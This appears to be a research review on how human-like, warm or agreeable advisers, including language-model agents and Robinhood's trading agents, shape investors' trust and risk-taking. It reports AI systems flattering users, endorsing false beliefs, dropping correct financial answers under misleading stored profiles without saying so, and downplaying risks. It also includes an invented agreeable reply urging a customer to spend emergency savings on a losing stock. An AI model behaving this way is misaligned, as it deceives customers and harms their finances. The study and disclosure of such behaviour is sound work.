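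An agent can easily praise a customer after a trade, but neither regulator tested praise on its own. Gathergood and colleagues summarise two experiments by other researchers. Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican found that celebratory messages and badges together were associated with 5.2% more trading. Broihanne found that confetti and encouraging messages did not affect risk-taking. These results are compatible because the first is about how much people traded and the second is about how much risk they took. The praise in such experiments is generic, whereas an agent could compliment a customer on the reasoning behind a particular trade.

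An agent can also mention what other people are buying. Ontario's results suggest that this could change which stocks customers choose without making them trade more often. The OSC predicts that a personalised version, such as telling customers what "investors like you" are buying, would influence customers at least as much as a list of popular stocks, but it hasn't tested this.

Copy trading is the closest match for an agent that proposes a specific trade, since both give the customer a stock and an amount to trade. Participants had to enter the copied trades by hand, and the OSC believes this made the effect smaller than it would be in a real app. An agent that fills in the order would remove that step. But the experiment only showed people moving between stocks of similar risk, so it can't establish that an agent's suggestions would lead them into riskier ones.

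The results for points, flashing prices and leaderboards are harder to apply to a conversation. Ontario's 39% measures the response to a small reward for each trade, not the effect of a friendly tone. None of the mock apps had a persona or let participants ask questions. An agent could help customers by stating the cost before each order, whereas the British app disclosed the 2% fee before trading began but did not highlight it after each trade.

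## Experiments with human-like financial advisers

Unlike the two regulators, researchers in marketing, finance and information systems have tested advisers that participants can talk to. Most were versions of a robo-adviser, software that asks customers about their finances and appetite for risk and then recommends a portfolio. Robo-advisers usually ask these questions on a form, but they can also ask them in a chat, using a human name and friendly remarks. This lets experimenters change the manner of the advice without changing its content. The advisers in these experiments were scripted or simulated, and the participants were volunteers rather than customers with savings at stake.

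### From a form to a chat

*Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust* (Hildebrand and Bergner, 2021) reports four experiments with existing investors. In the first, 307 people answered the same questions in the same order through a form, a plain chat, or a chat that added emoticons and acknowledgements such as "Great, thanks!". They then rated their affective trust on a seven-point scale, including how much they agreed that the system had shown them a warm and caring attitude.

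Average trust was 3.27 for the form, 3.90 for the plain chat and 4.37 for the friendly chat. Participants who used either chat thought better of the firm than those who used the form, and were more inclined to believe that the firm cared about their welfare. The friendly chat did not strengthen that belief significantly more than the plain chat did.

Of the four experiments, only this one separated the effect of warmth from that of dialogue, and it didn't ask anyone to invest. The other three compared the form with the friendly chat, so their results combine the two effects.

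| Participants | Outcome | Form | Friendly chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 309 | Average share of a virtual stake invested | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| 309 (same experiment) | People who invested the whole stake | 7.8% | 19.4% |
| 154 | People who accepted a portfolio that contradicted their risk profile | 40.0% | 73.4% |
| 259 | Average share placed in higher-fee funds, from a suggested starting point of 30% | 32.8% | 41.9% |

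The 309 people in the investment game each received 100,000 virtual coins and a portfolio matched to their answers. They decided how many coins to let the robo-adviser invest, and any coins they held back earned nothing. The researchers paid one randomly chosen participant 1% of any profit in dollars, so a gain of 8,000 coins was worth $80. Nobody could lose their own money, which probably made both groups bolder than they would be with their savings but doesn't explain why the chat group invested more.

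In the experiment with 154 people, the adviser was designed to recommend the wrong portfolio. Cautious investors, who scored at or below the midpoint of the risk scale, received a growth portfolio with 85% in shares, while bolder investors received a portfolio with 5% in shares. Among cautious investors, 71.2% of chat users accepted the overly risky portfolio, compared with 38.0% of form users. Among bolder investors, 80.0% of chat users accepted the overly safe one, compared with 44.0% of form users.

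The chat therefore made people more likely to follow advice, whether it was to take more risk or less, but it doesn't seem to have made them want more risk. A firm could have used the same chat to persuade customers to hold safer investments. Judging by the published percentages, about seven in ten participants were cautious, so the chat led more people in this sample to take too much risk than too little.

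Hildebrand and Bergner call these portfolios "objectively wrong", which is a little strong for people near the middle of the scale. Someone exactly at the midpoint received the growth portfolio, but the investment game's balanced portfolio, with 30% in shares, would have suited them better. The advice fit that person poorly, but it wasn't the opposite of what they needed.

In the last experiment, the researchers told 259 people that an ideal portfolio would hold 30% in actively managed investments, where managers try to beat the market, and 70% in passive ones. The adviser then recommended raising the active share, even though this would mean higher annual fees. Chat users raised it by about 12 percentage points on average, and form users by less than 3. If active funds charged 1% a year and passive funds 0.1%, the nine-point difference would cost a chat user with a $10,000 portfolio only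 about $8 a year.

Half the participants saw a prominent warning that the software might be programmed to act in the interest of the company providing it. Chat users who saw the warning put 39.7% in active funds, compared with 44.0% for those who didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but with roughly 65 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even with the warning, chat users put more into active funds than form users who saw no warning.

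The length of the chat could also have affected the results. Across the experiments, the chat took an average of 288 seconds to complete, compared with 162 for the form. People who spend longer answering questions may feel that the recommendation fits them better, or may be reluctant to waste the effort. A form that took as long as the chat would have helped to separate the effect of time from the effect of conversation.

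### What the trust model shows about cause

Hildebrand and Bergner explain their results with a mediation model, in which one thing affects another by way of a third. For the experiment on fees, the proposed path is:

**friendly chat → more affective trust → more money in the recommended funds**

The chat raised affective trust by 1.79 points, and each additional point of trust was associated with another 2.42 percentage points in active funds. On these figures, trust would account for about 4.3 percentage points (1.79 × 2.42), a little under half of the 9.2-percentage-point gap between chat and form users. Other factors, such as the longer time spent or the ease of agreeing in a conversation, would have to account for the rest.

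The evidence that the chat raised trust is stronger than the evidence that trust led people to choose active funds. The researchers randomly assigned people to the chat or the form, so the chat very likely caused the rise in trust. They didn't randomly assign trust, so it may be linked to choosing active funds only because some people both trust advisers easily and like the idea of beating the market.

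In the investment game and the experiment on fees, participants reported their trust in the adviser after making their decisions. Someone who has just taken an adviser's suggestion has a reason to rate the adviser kindly, so the decision could have produced some of the trust. The experiments give good evidence that the friendly chat changed what people did, but much weaker evidence that it did so by increasing their trust.

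To test properly whether trust affects decisions, researchers would have to change trust directly. They could, for example, give a random half of the chat users a reason to doubt the adviser's goodwill before they decide. If trust explains the chat's advantage, that advantage should shrink in that half. The warning about the company's interests came close to such a test, but the researchers introduced it as a possible remedy, and it had no clear effect on decisions.

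### Trust and perceived risk

The model of affective trust also leaves out perceived risk, so it can't show whether people accepted a risky portfolio because it seemed safer or accepted it knowing it was risky. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) measured perceived risk along with affective trust and cognitive trust, which is based on judgments of competence.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,256 people, more than 90% of them in the United States, to one of eight versions of a simulated AI adviser. The adviser had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, the name David or a numbered bot name, and a friendly or machine-like writing style. Guided by suggested prompts, participants asked it how to invest their savings and received a recommendation. They then rated the adviser and said how risky it would be to follow its advice.

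Friendly writing raised ratings of how human the adviser seemed by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and the photo raised them by 0.20. The name made no difference. None of these cues, separately or in combination, had a significant effect on either kind of trust. This randomised part of the experiment gives little support to the idea that a friendlier style makes people trust an adviser more.

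The trust pathways in the paper start with how human each participant found the adviser, whichever version they used. People who rated it one point more human reported 0.22 points more cognitive trust and 0.40 points more affective trust. Each additional point of cognitive trust was associated with about 0.3 points less perceived risk. Affective trust was associated with slightly higher perceived risk in several versions of the analysis and had no significant association with it in the others. According to the abstract, both kinds of trust reduce perceived risk, but the paper's results support this only for cognitive trust.

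These findings are compatible with Hildebrand and Bergner's. A customer may accept an investment from a friendly adviser without thinking it any safer, perhaps because they like the adviser or find it awkward to refuse. If so, telling them about the risk might not change their decision, since they may already know about it.

Reani and colleagues found that the pattern varied with self-rated financial knowledge. Both for people whose knowledge was well below average and for those well above it, a more human-seeming adviser was associated with more cognitive trust and, through that trust, lower perceived risk. The reduction in perceived risk was 0.09 points for the less knowledgeable group and 0.06 for the more knowledgeable group.

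Among knowledgeable people, however, a more human-seeming adviser was also associated with a 0.16-point increase in perceived risk, independent of trust. This outweighed the reduction linked to trust, for a net increase of about 0.1. The researchers suggest that experienced investors may see a warm tone as a sales tactic. Among people with little knowledge, the separate increase was too small to distinguish from zero, so their perceived risk probably fell slightly overall.

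The result for knowledgeable people is tentative. Their increase in perceived risk differed significantly from other people's in only some versions of the analysis. Even the fuller models explained only about 7% of the variation in perceived risk. Participants also rated their own knowledge, so some of the "experts" may have been confident rather than knowledgeable.

In *Risk Perception and Risk Behavior in Response to Service Robot Anthropomorphism*, Aubel, Pikturniene and Joye (2022) asked 293 people to imagine using a bank staffed by a robot. Each person saw one of four pictures, which ranged from a mechanical-looking robot to a real person presented as a robot. Nobody had to invest anything, and the experiment measured perceived risk but not behaviour. The distinction matters because appearance can change one without changing the other.

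People who saw a picture of a robot with realistic human features worried more about giving the bank their personal information than those who saw a cartoonish humanoid. Participants also chose between safe and risky investments, such as a certain return of 2.5% or a 25% chance of 10% and otherwise nothing. The picture made no significant difference to these choices. A picture is a much weaker cue than a conversation, and the worries were about the bank rather than the investments. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a change in perceived risk changes how much risk people take.

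### When people avoid a human-like adviser

In some experiments, human-like features made people less receptive to advice. Hodge, Mendoza and Sinha (2021) tested giving a robo-adviser a name in *The Effect of Humanizing Robo-Advisors on Investor Judgments*. In the working-paper version, they report that investors were more likely to follow a robo-adviser with fewer human characteristics, but a human adviser with more. Naming the robo-adviser tended to help when its task was simple, but not when it was complex.

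*When do robo-advisors make us better investors?* (Back, Morana and Spann, 2023) examines what happens when customers have to ask for advice. In its trading game, participants received 2,000 units of play money and could trade six assets over ten rounds. Each asset's price rose by 6% or fell by 5% in every round, and some assets were more likely to rise than others. Participants didn't know which, but the asset that had risen the most was the most likely to be one of these. The best strategy was therefore to buy the most expensive asset and sell the rest.

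In the first experiment, 195 people in a Karlsruhe laboratory played with or without access to a chatbot called Charles, which had a human picture and recommended this strategy to anyone who asked for advice. Access to Charles reduced the usual tendency to sell winning investments and keep losing ones. Participants with access took 23% of their opportunities to sell at a loss, compared with 14% for those without it.

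The group with Charles also kept more of their wealth in risky assets, 75% compared with 64% for the group without him, so the adviser clearly increased risk-taking. They finished with more money on average, 2,137 units compared with 2,060, because the assets tended to rise in value and his advice was sound. But the experiment compared having an adviser with having none, so it can't show whether his human features contributed to these results.

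The second experiment, run online with 407 people recruited through a laboratory in Munich, tested those features. Some participants had Charles, while others had a plain button marked "Recommendation" that produced the same advice. People asked Charles for advice 3.1 times on average but pressed the button 5.5 times. Almost 30% of those with Charles never asked for advice, compared with 12.5% of those with the button.

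Back and colleagues suggest that asking a human-like adviser for help feels more like giving up independence. A simpler possible explanation is that clicking a button is easier than typing a question. The researchers doubt this because people sent Charles almost as many messages, counting small talk, as others made clicks. But people willing to type a greeting once may not want to type a request in every round.

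Two further groups received advice automatically at the start of each round, one from Charles and the other from the plain version. When people had to ask for advice, those with Charles seemed slightly more prone to hold on to losing investments, although the evidence was only marginally significant. When the advice came automatically, there was no sign that Charles's human features had this effect. By removing the need to ask, the researchers intervened in the middle step, which was only measured in the trust model.

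The final holdings follow the same pattern. When participants had to request advice, those with Charles ended with an average of 1,497 units in risky assets, compared with 1,688 for those with the button. When the advice arrived automatically, the averages were 1,643 and 1,648. Individual results varied so widely that the 191-unit gap in the first case could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that a human-like adviser leads people to take more risk when they have to request its advice.

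*Do Robo-Advisors Make Us Better Investors?* (Back, Morana and Spann, 2021), an earlier paper from the same project, adds that people who did ask the human-like adviser were more likely to follow its advice. Those people had chosen to ask, so they may have been more open to its advice from the start. But the finding suggests a way to reconcile these experiments, because an adviser's influence depends on both how often people receive its advice and how often they follow it. If human features halved the number of requests but doubled the chance that people acted on each answer, overall behaviour would stay about the same.

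Hildebrand and Bergner gave everyone a recommendation, so their results depended only on whether people followed it. In a real app, an agent with the same persona might influence customers less if it waits for questions than if it messages them first. If so, unprompted messages would be more of a concern than a chat window that customers have to open, but no experiment here has tested this directly.

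The experiments also made different comparisons. Hildebrand and Bergner's largest effects came from replacing a form with a friendly chat, whereas Hodge and colleagues changed a name. Reani and colleagues compared eight versions of a chat, so any benefit of dialogue itself would have been the same in each. It is quite possible that conversation makes people more receptive to advice and that a name or a friendly phrase adds little. If so, giving an app's existing chat a warmer persona would put customers at less risk than the comparison with a form suggests.

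In *Differences in Investment Behavior*, Eichler and Schwab (2025) found no significant differences in trust or perceived risk between a form-based robo-adviser, a conversational one and a human adviser. Their 165 participants watched short animated videos of someone else dealing with each adviser and imagined investing up to $1,000. Watching a conversation may not build trust the way taking part in one does.

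The questions may also have contributed to this null result. Eichler and Schwab meant to measure affective trust, but they asked about things like the adviser's track record and the thoroughness of its analysis, which have more to do with competence. They did find that people with high financial literacy saw the conversational adviser as riskier when the accompanying news was bad. This agrees with Reani and colleagues' result for knowledgeable investors, which makes both findings more persuasive.

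### Robots that encourage people to go on

The advisers described so far only recommended an investment. An agent in a trading or betting app could also urge a hesitant customer to continue. *The Robot Made Me Do It* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest test of such encouragement, in which a robot talked to people while they played a game of risk.

In the game, called the balloon analogue risk task, each press of the space bar inflates a balloon on a computer screen and adds one penny to a temporary bank. The player can collect the money and move on to the next balloon at any time, but loses that balloon's money if it bursts first. Each player gets 30 balloons. The chance of bursting is 1 in 128 on the first press, 1 in 127 on the second, and so on, until the balloon is certain to burst on press 128.

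Someone who plans to stop after *k* presses therefore has a 1 − *k*/128 chance of collecting *k* pence. The average earnings per balloon are:

**average earnings = *k* × (1 − *k*/128) pence**

Stopping at 20 presses earns about 17p on average, and stopping at 40 earns 27.5p. Average earnings peak at 32p with 64 presses and then fall, so people who tend to stop early would earn more on average by taking more risk.

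Hanoch and colleagues randomly assigned 180 psychology students, most of them women, to play a balloon-pumping game alone, beside a silent robot, or beside a robot that encouraged them. The robot was a Pepper, a humanoid about 1.2 metres tall. When a player stopped before 50 pumps, or when a balloon burst, the encouraging robot made a remark such as "Why did you stop pumping?" It took these remarks from a script in random order, so it couldn't tailor them to the player as a sycophantic language model could.

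| Measure | Encouraging robot compared with playing alone | Encouraging robot compared with silent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Presses (median) | 1.23 times as many | 1.22 times as many |
| Burst balloons (median) | 1.38 times as many | 1.38 times as many |
| Earnings (average) | 1.20 times as much | 1.16 times as much |

The silent robot had almost no effect, so the effect came from the encouragement rather than the robot's presence. Encouraged players burst more balloons but still earned more, because the robot pushed them toward the most profitable number of presses. In a casino game with a negative average return, the same remarks would have cost them money.

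The researchers also compared how many times people pressed to inflate a balloon just before and just after one burst. Those playing alone pressed about 19% fewer times afterwards. Encouraged players pressed 13% more, but the increase was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show loss chasing. It does suggest that encouragement can weaken the caution that normally follows a loss, although players beside the silent robot didn't cut back significantly either.

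The statistical test for presses probably overstates the certainty of the result, because it assumes that players differ from one another much less than they usually do in this game. The difference in earnings was also significant, and the test used for it was more suitable. A simpler explanation than social pressure is that students may have taken "Why did you stop pumping?" as a hint about how to play, since the robot had explained the rules.

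*Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2023) used the same game with 113 teenagers and an on-screen avatar, which is closer to an agent in an app than a robot is. Those the avatar encouraged pressed 1,202 times on average, almost the same as when they had played alone (1,204). The effect of encouragement may therefore depend on having a physical robot in the room, or on the players' age. Playing alone first could also have mattered, because the teenagers had already explored how far they could go.

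The avatar was more successful at holding people back. When it told teenagers to be careful or slow down, their presses fell by 10%, from 1,158 to 1,042. Players given a human-looking avatar took no more or less risk than those given a robotic one. A closer connection with a robot didn't seem to affect risk-taking either. In *Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots* (2024), 56 people played the balloon game with a robot that suggested when to inflate and when to collect. Those who had customised their robot inflated the balloons about as far as those who hadn't.

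## Language-model advisers with different personalities

The scripted advisers gave the same advice regardless of their manner. A language model writes each reply from scratch, so an instruction to sound cheerful can also change which facts the customer hears. Language-model advisers are closer to what trading and betting apps now offer, but they make the effect of warmth harder to isolate.

### Two personalities and four shares

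For *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people at a university who were interested in investing. Half compared an adviser that used their investment preferences with one that didn't, and the other half compared two advisers with different personalities. After the researchers discarded invalid data, 29 people remained in the first group and 31 in the second. The advisers ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta.

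Each participant played an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends or a risk-taker who looked for undervalued companies. The adviser asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four shares, each in a separate conversation. Afterwards the participant ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in each, rated the adviser, and repeated the exercise with the other adviser.

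The researchers told one adviser to be high in extroversion, agreeableness and openness, and low in conscientiousness and neuroticism. They told the other, "conscientious" adviser to have the opposite level of each trait.

A financial expert had scored each share by how many of the investor's three preferences it met. To compare a participant's ranking with the expert's, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and close to 0 on average when they are unrelated. For four shares with no ties, the formula is:

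**rank correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 10**

Suppose the expert's order is A, B, C, D. A participant who answers B, A, C, D places two shares one position off, so the squared differences sum to 1 + 1 = 2 and the correlation is 0.8. A participant who answers C, B, A, D places two shares two positions off, so the sum is 4 + 4 = 8 and the correlation is 0.2.

| Measure | Extroverted adviser | Conscientious adviser |
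|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the expert | 0.122 | 0.26 |
| Willingness to use the adviser (out of 7) | 5.46 | 4.89 |
| Emotional trust (out of 7) | 5.15 | 5.04 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence (out of 7) | 6.08 | 5.96 |

Participants were significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser (p = 0.005), but the two trust ratings did not differ significantly. Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for the gap in ranking quality, and a rough calculation suggests it could easily be due to chance. If people ranked four shares at random, their correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.58. With around 30 people per adviser, the two averages would have to differ by roughly 0.3 to be statistically significant, and they differed by 0.14.

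The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people preferred the extroverted adviser, but only weak evidence that it led them to make worse choices. The abstract also reports greater emotional trust in the extroverted adviser, but that result appears only among people whose preferences both advisers had recorded successfully. Judging by the published averages, that group had 17 people.

The advisers' wording clearly differed, with the extroverted one using more positive words and the conscientious one using more negative and uncertain words. The researchers read the conversations and found that the extroverted adviser dwelt on a share's attractions and passed over serious drawbacks. This could plausibly lead customers to take more risk, since those who hear little about the drawbacks have less reason to hold back.

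How accurately the adviser recorded the investor's preferences seems to have mattered more than its personality. In the first group, the correlation averaged 0.481 when the personalised adviser had recorded most of the preferences correctly and −0.228 when it hadn't. Yet participants rated the personalised and unpersonalised advisers almost identically on most questions, and gave little sign of noticing which one served them better.

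These results do not measure risk directly. The expert ranked shares by how well they suited each investor, and a volatile share could suit the risk-taking investor. Participants were also acting out someone else's preferences with no money at stake. The personas differed in five traits, so the extroverted adviser's weaker result might have come from its low conscientiousness, which a firm could leave out when designing a warm agent.

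### How training can produce agreement

A firm can write a persona into an agent's instructions, but the underlying model already has tendencies from its training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

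Suppose a customer asks for an opinion on a rash trade. In this invented example, a candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while an agreeable answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.66. If accuracy and approval count equally, the agreeable answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. A broker that also rewarded completed orders would favor the agreeable answer further, because an agent that talked a customer out of a trade would earn nothing for that part of the score.

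Something similar happened at OpenAI with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The results of the company's pre-launch tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users. A trading app that judged a new agent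 by customer satisfaction could easily make the same mistake.

Training a model to sound warm can also make it agree with users more, even if the training doesn't reward agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

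The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, as customers of betting and trading apps often will after a loss.

To check whether training in general caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The error rates of these versions ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. Warmth training barely lowered scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except in the smallest model, so a firm that relied on such tests would probably miss the increase in errors.

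The researchers suggest two possible causes. People who write warmly often avoid contradicting each other, and a model may learn the two habits together. Human raters may also reward warmth over correctness when the two conflict.

Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm. This matters because a written instruction is the easiest way for a broker to give an agent a persona. The test questions also had clear right answers, whereas nobody knows whether a share will recover. An agent that agrees too readily with a hopeful forecast is therefore harder to catch than one that agrees with a false statement about medicine.

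### What agreement does to the person asking

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how people respond to a model that takes their side. It first reports that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When members of an online forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

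The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people described a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who received endorsements rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the other group and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They were also 13% more likely to want to use the model again.

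In another of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied agreement and tone separately, giving 804 people an answer that was either supportive or critical, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The supportive answers changed people's judgements, but the style made no significant difference. Together with the results on warmth training, this suggests that a warm persona is dangerous mainly when it also makes the agent agree with customers more, and that a friendly agent that still contradicts them may do little harm.

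Quarrels are very different from investments, and nobody in these experiments placed a trade. The experiments also compared an approving model with a disapproving one, without a neutral model, so some of the difference may have come from criticism making people more modest rather than from praise making them more confident.

Many users can't spot a sycophantic adviser. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 students repair faulty machine-learning programs with the help of two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot but rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. A firm is therefore unlikely to learn of the problem from user ratings.

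People don't always follow the adviser they like best, however. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) assigned 360 people to one of eight chatbots with different personalities that discussed giving to charity. Personality had no overall effect on donations. Participants found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to give more after talking to them. Donating may work differently from investing, since sadness can be a reason to donate, but the result is a reason not to treat a rise in trust or liking as proof that people will act on the advice.

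### Two replies about a losing position

In an invented case, a customer bought 100 shares at $50, and the price has fallen to $35. The customer writes, "I'm down $1,500 and I feel stupid, but I know it'll bounce back. I want to use my emergency savings to buy another 100." Two agents with the same friendly manner could reply quite differently:

| Part of the reply | Agreeable agent | Candid agent |
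|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | "I'm sorry, that's a painful loss." | "I'm sorry, that's a painful loss." |
| The customer's belief | "You know this company, and it takes conviction to stay the course." | "It might recover, but the fall in price doesn't make that more likely." |
| The arithmetic | "Buying 100 more cuts your average cost to $42.50, so a 21% rise gets you back to even." | "Buying 100 more cuts your average cost to $42.50. But if the price drops another 20%, you'll lose a further $1,400 instead of $700." |
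| The savings | Nothing | "You might need that money while the price is still down." |
| The next step | "Shall I set up the order?" | "If you didn't own any of these shares, would you buy them today?" |

Both replies start out equally kind, and all their figures are correct. Without the second purchase, the price would have to rise 43% for the customer to break even, so the agreeable agent's 21% sounds like progress. The required rise is smaller only because the customer would have twice as many shares at stake.

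One agent treats the customer's belief as true and uses it to argue for buying. The candid agent leaves open whether the belief is true and adds the two facts that count against the plan. It doesn't forbid the purchase, which could turn out well. It ends by asking whether the customer wants the shares for their own sake or is trying to win back the $1,500, which would be loss chasing.

### How newer models compare

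Most of the evidence on warmth and agreement comes from models that developers have since replaced. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites an audit by the AI company Anthropic that covers a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. On a sycophancy scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 across roughly 4,000 test investigations, and the earlier Opus 5 averaged 1.77.

These scores are low, but an average can hide rare lapses. Anthropic's measure covers unprompted praise, agreement and contrition, so it may reveal little about an agent that a broker has told to be encouraging. The audit is also general, so it doesn't show how the model would answer a customer who wants to double a losing position.

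A language model can defer to customers without flattering them. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models based their investment recommendations mainly on how much risk clients said they could tolerate. They gave little weight to clients' age, income, need for ready cash or how long they could invest. People tend to overstate their risk tolerance when markets are rising, so an agent that relied on their answers would suggest the most risk after prices had already climbed.

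The choice of model may also affect the advice, even before a firm adds a persona. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) compared how three families of models answered investor questions. GPT's answers were moderately aggressive and varied the most, Gemini's were moderately risky but consistent, and Llama's were more cautious. All three adjusted their answers, to different degrees, when assigned an investor's age, wealth or experience.

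### When an agent remembers what the customer believes

Agents increasingly store information about their users, and OpenAI noted that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such information could lead a model away from a correct financial answer. The researchers work at Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses.

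The researchers tested eight models on two sets of tasks. In FinanceBench, a model receives extracts from company filings and answers questions about them, such as how much a company spent on equipment in a given year. In Finance Agent, the model must find the documents with software tools and then calculate the answer.

The researchers pressured the model in several ways. In some tests, the user rejected the model's answer and asked it to try again, or proposed a wrong answer. In others, the model received an invented user profile that conflicted with the right answer, either in the prompt or from a memory tool. One profile described a senior analyst who had complained about AI assistants that put a company's annual growth above 18%, and who could reject AI tools for the whole team.

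| Condition | GPT-5.2, FinanceBench | Claude Opus 4.5, FinanceBench | GPT-5.2, Finance Agent | Claude Opus 4.5, Finance Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added information | 87% | 89% | 67% | 65% |
| Harmless personal details | 83% | 83% | 65% | 67% |
| User rejects the answer | 91% | 83% | 67% | 63% |
| User proposes a wrong answer | 87% | 69% | 69% | 44% |
| Conflicting profile in the prompt | 49% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
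| Conflicting profile from a memory tool | 79% | 73% | 60% | 54% |

GPT-5.2 stayed mostly accurate when users openly disagreed with it, but the conflicting profile in the prompt cut its accuracy on FinanceBench from 87% to 49%. Harmless details, such as a liking for short answers, lowered accuracy by only a few points, so the extra text alone can't explain the fall. Claude Opus 4.5 was less consistent. On Finance Agent, the profile in the prompt had little effect on its accuracy, but its accuracy fell when the user proposed a wrong answer. The paper's tables give conflicting accuracy figures for three of the other models.

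When the prompt contained a conflicting profile, 76% of GPT-5.2's wrong answers on FinanceBench did not mention the profile's influence, and neither did 58% of Opus 4.5's. A customer who reads such an answer cannot tell that the analysis repeats their own opinion.

Some of these "wrong" answers are debatable, though. According to one profile, the user's team used a simplified formula to calculate how long it takes to pay suppliers. A human assistant might reasonably use the team's formula, ideally with a note saying so, but the test would count the result as an error. Zhao and colleagues also wrote the profiles to mislead the models, so a typical customer's stored preferences would probably cause fewer errors.

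They tried three remedies on FinanceBench with the profile in the prompt:

- **Filtering:** A second language model removed biased statements before the main model read the prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 67% for GPT-5.2 and from 55% to 71% for Opus 4.5.
- **Reliability labels:** The researchers marked the profile as 0.05 reliable and the company documents as 0.95. GPT-5.2 reached 65%, and Opus 4.5 reached 83%, the same as with harmless details.
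- **Training:** They trained a small open model, GPT-OSS 20B, on financial questions that included misleading profiles. Its accuracy rose only from 36% to 38%.

The labels worked well for Opus 4.5, but the researchers already knew which information was misleading. A trading app would have to identify it, often from a single message. In the invented case, a filter should stop the agent from treating the customer's prediction that the shares will bounce back as evidence. It should keep the fact that the money comes from emergency savings, because that is one of the best reasons not to buy. A filter that removed everything personal would make the agent less able to flatter the customer, but also unable to tell whether the trade suited them.

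## Robinhood Agents: software that trades on a customer's instructions

The advisers in those experiments could recommend a share but couldn't buy it, so they had to persuade someone before any money was invested. Robinhood now offers its customers a language model that can recommend shares and buy them, and that can keep trading while they sleep. An agent with permission to trade can take risks the customer never considered, so how the model itself handles money matters as much as how it talks to customers.

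### From a developers' tool to 29 million customers

Robinhood launched its first version on 27 May 2026 for people who already used an AI agent. They could link agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents use another company's data and services. Robinhood (2026) said at launch that the agent could trade only in a separate account, with money the customer had moved there. It suggested uses such as checking a portfolio for too much exposure to one industry, or buying shares after a sharp fall and selling them when they recovered.

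The agents could trade only shares at first. Robinhood added options within weeks and announced on 1 July that crypto would be next. According to Barchart's *Robinhood Markets Bets on Agentic AI Trading*, finance chief Shiv Verma told an investor conference that the product was for developers and people already comfortable with AI, not novices.

Four months later, at the end of September, Robinhood began to offer all of its roughly 29 million customers a version that novices could use (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). The customer names the agent, chooses a model (OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol, or Anthropic's Opus 4.8), and types instructions in plain English, which can be as simple as "Buy $200 of Ford stock".

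Naming the agent probably matters little, since a name made no difference to trust in Reani and colleagues' experiment.

A more consequential feature is the Loop, a standing instruction that the agent keeps carrying out. A customer might tell the agent to check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold, or to look for opportunities all night.

Robinhood's September release has the first three controls in this table, and the company announced the other two with the May version.

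| Control | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The money the agent can trade with | The customer can keep topping it up |
| Limit on how much the agent trades at a time | The size of a trade | The number of trades |
| Optional confirmation | Any trade the customer turns down | Everything, if the customer doesn't choose it |
| Push notification for each trade, with a live activity feed | How long a mistake goes unnoticed | The trade has already happened |
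| Button to disconnect the agent | Further trading | The customer has to be awake and watching |

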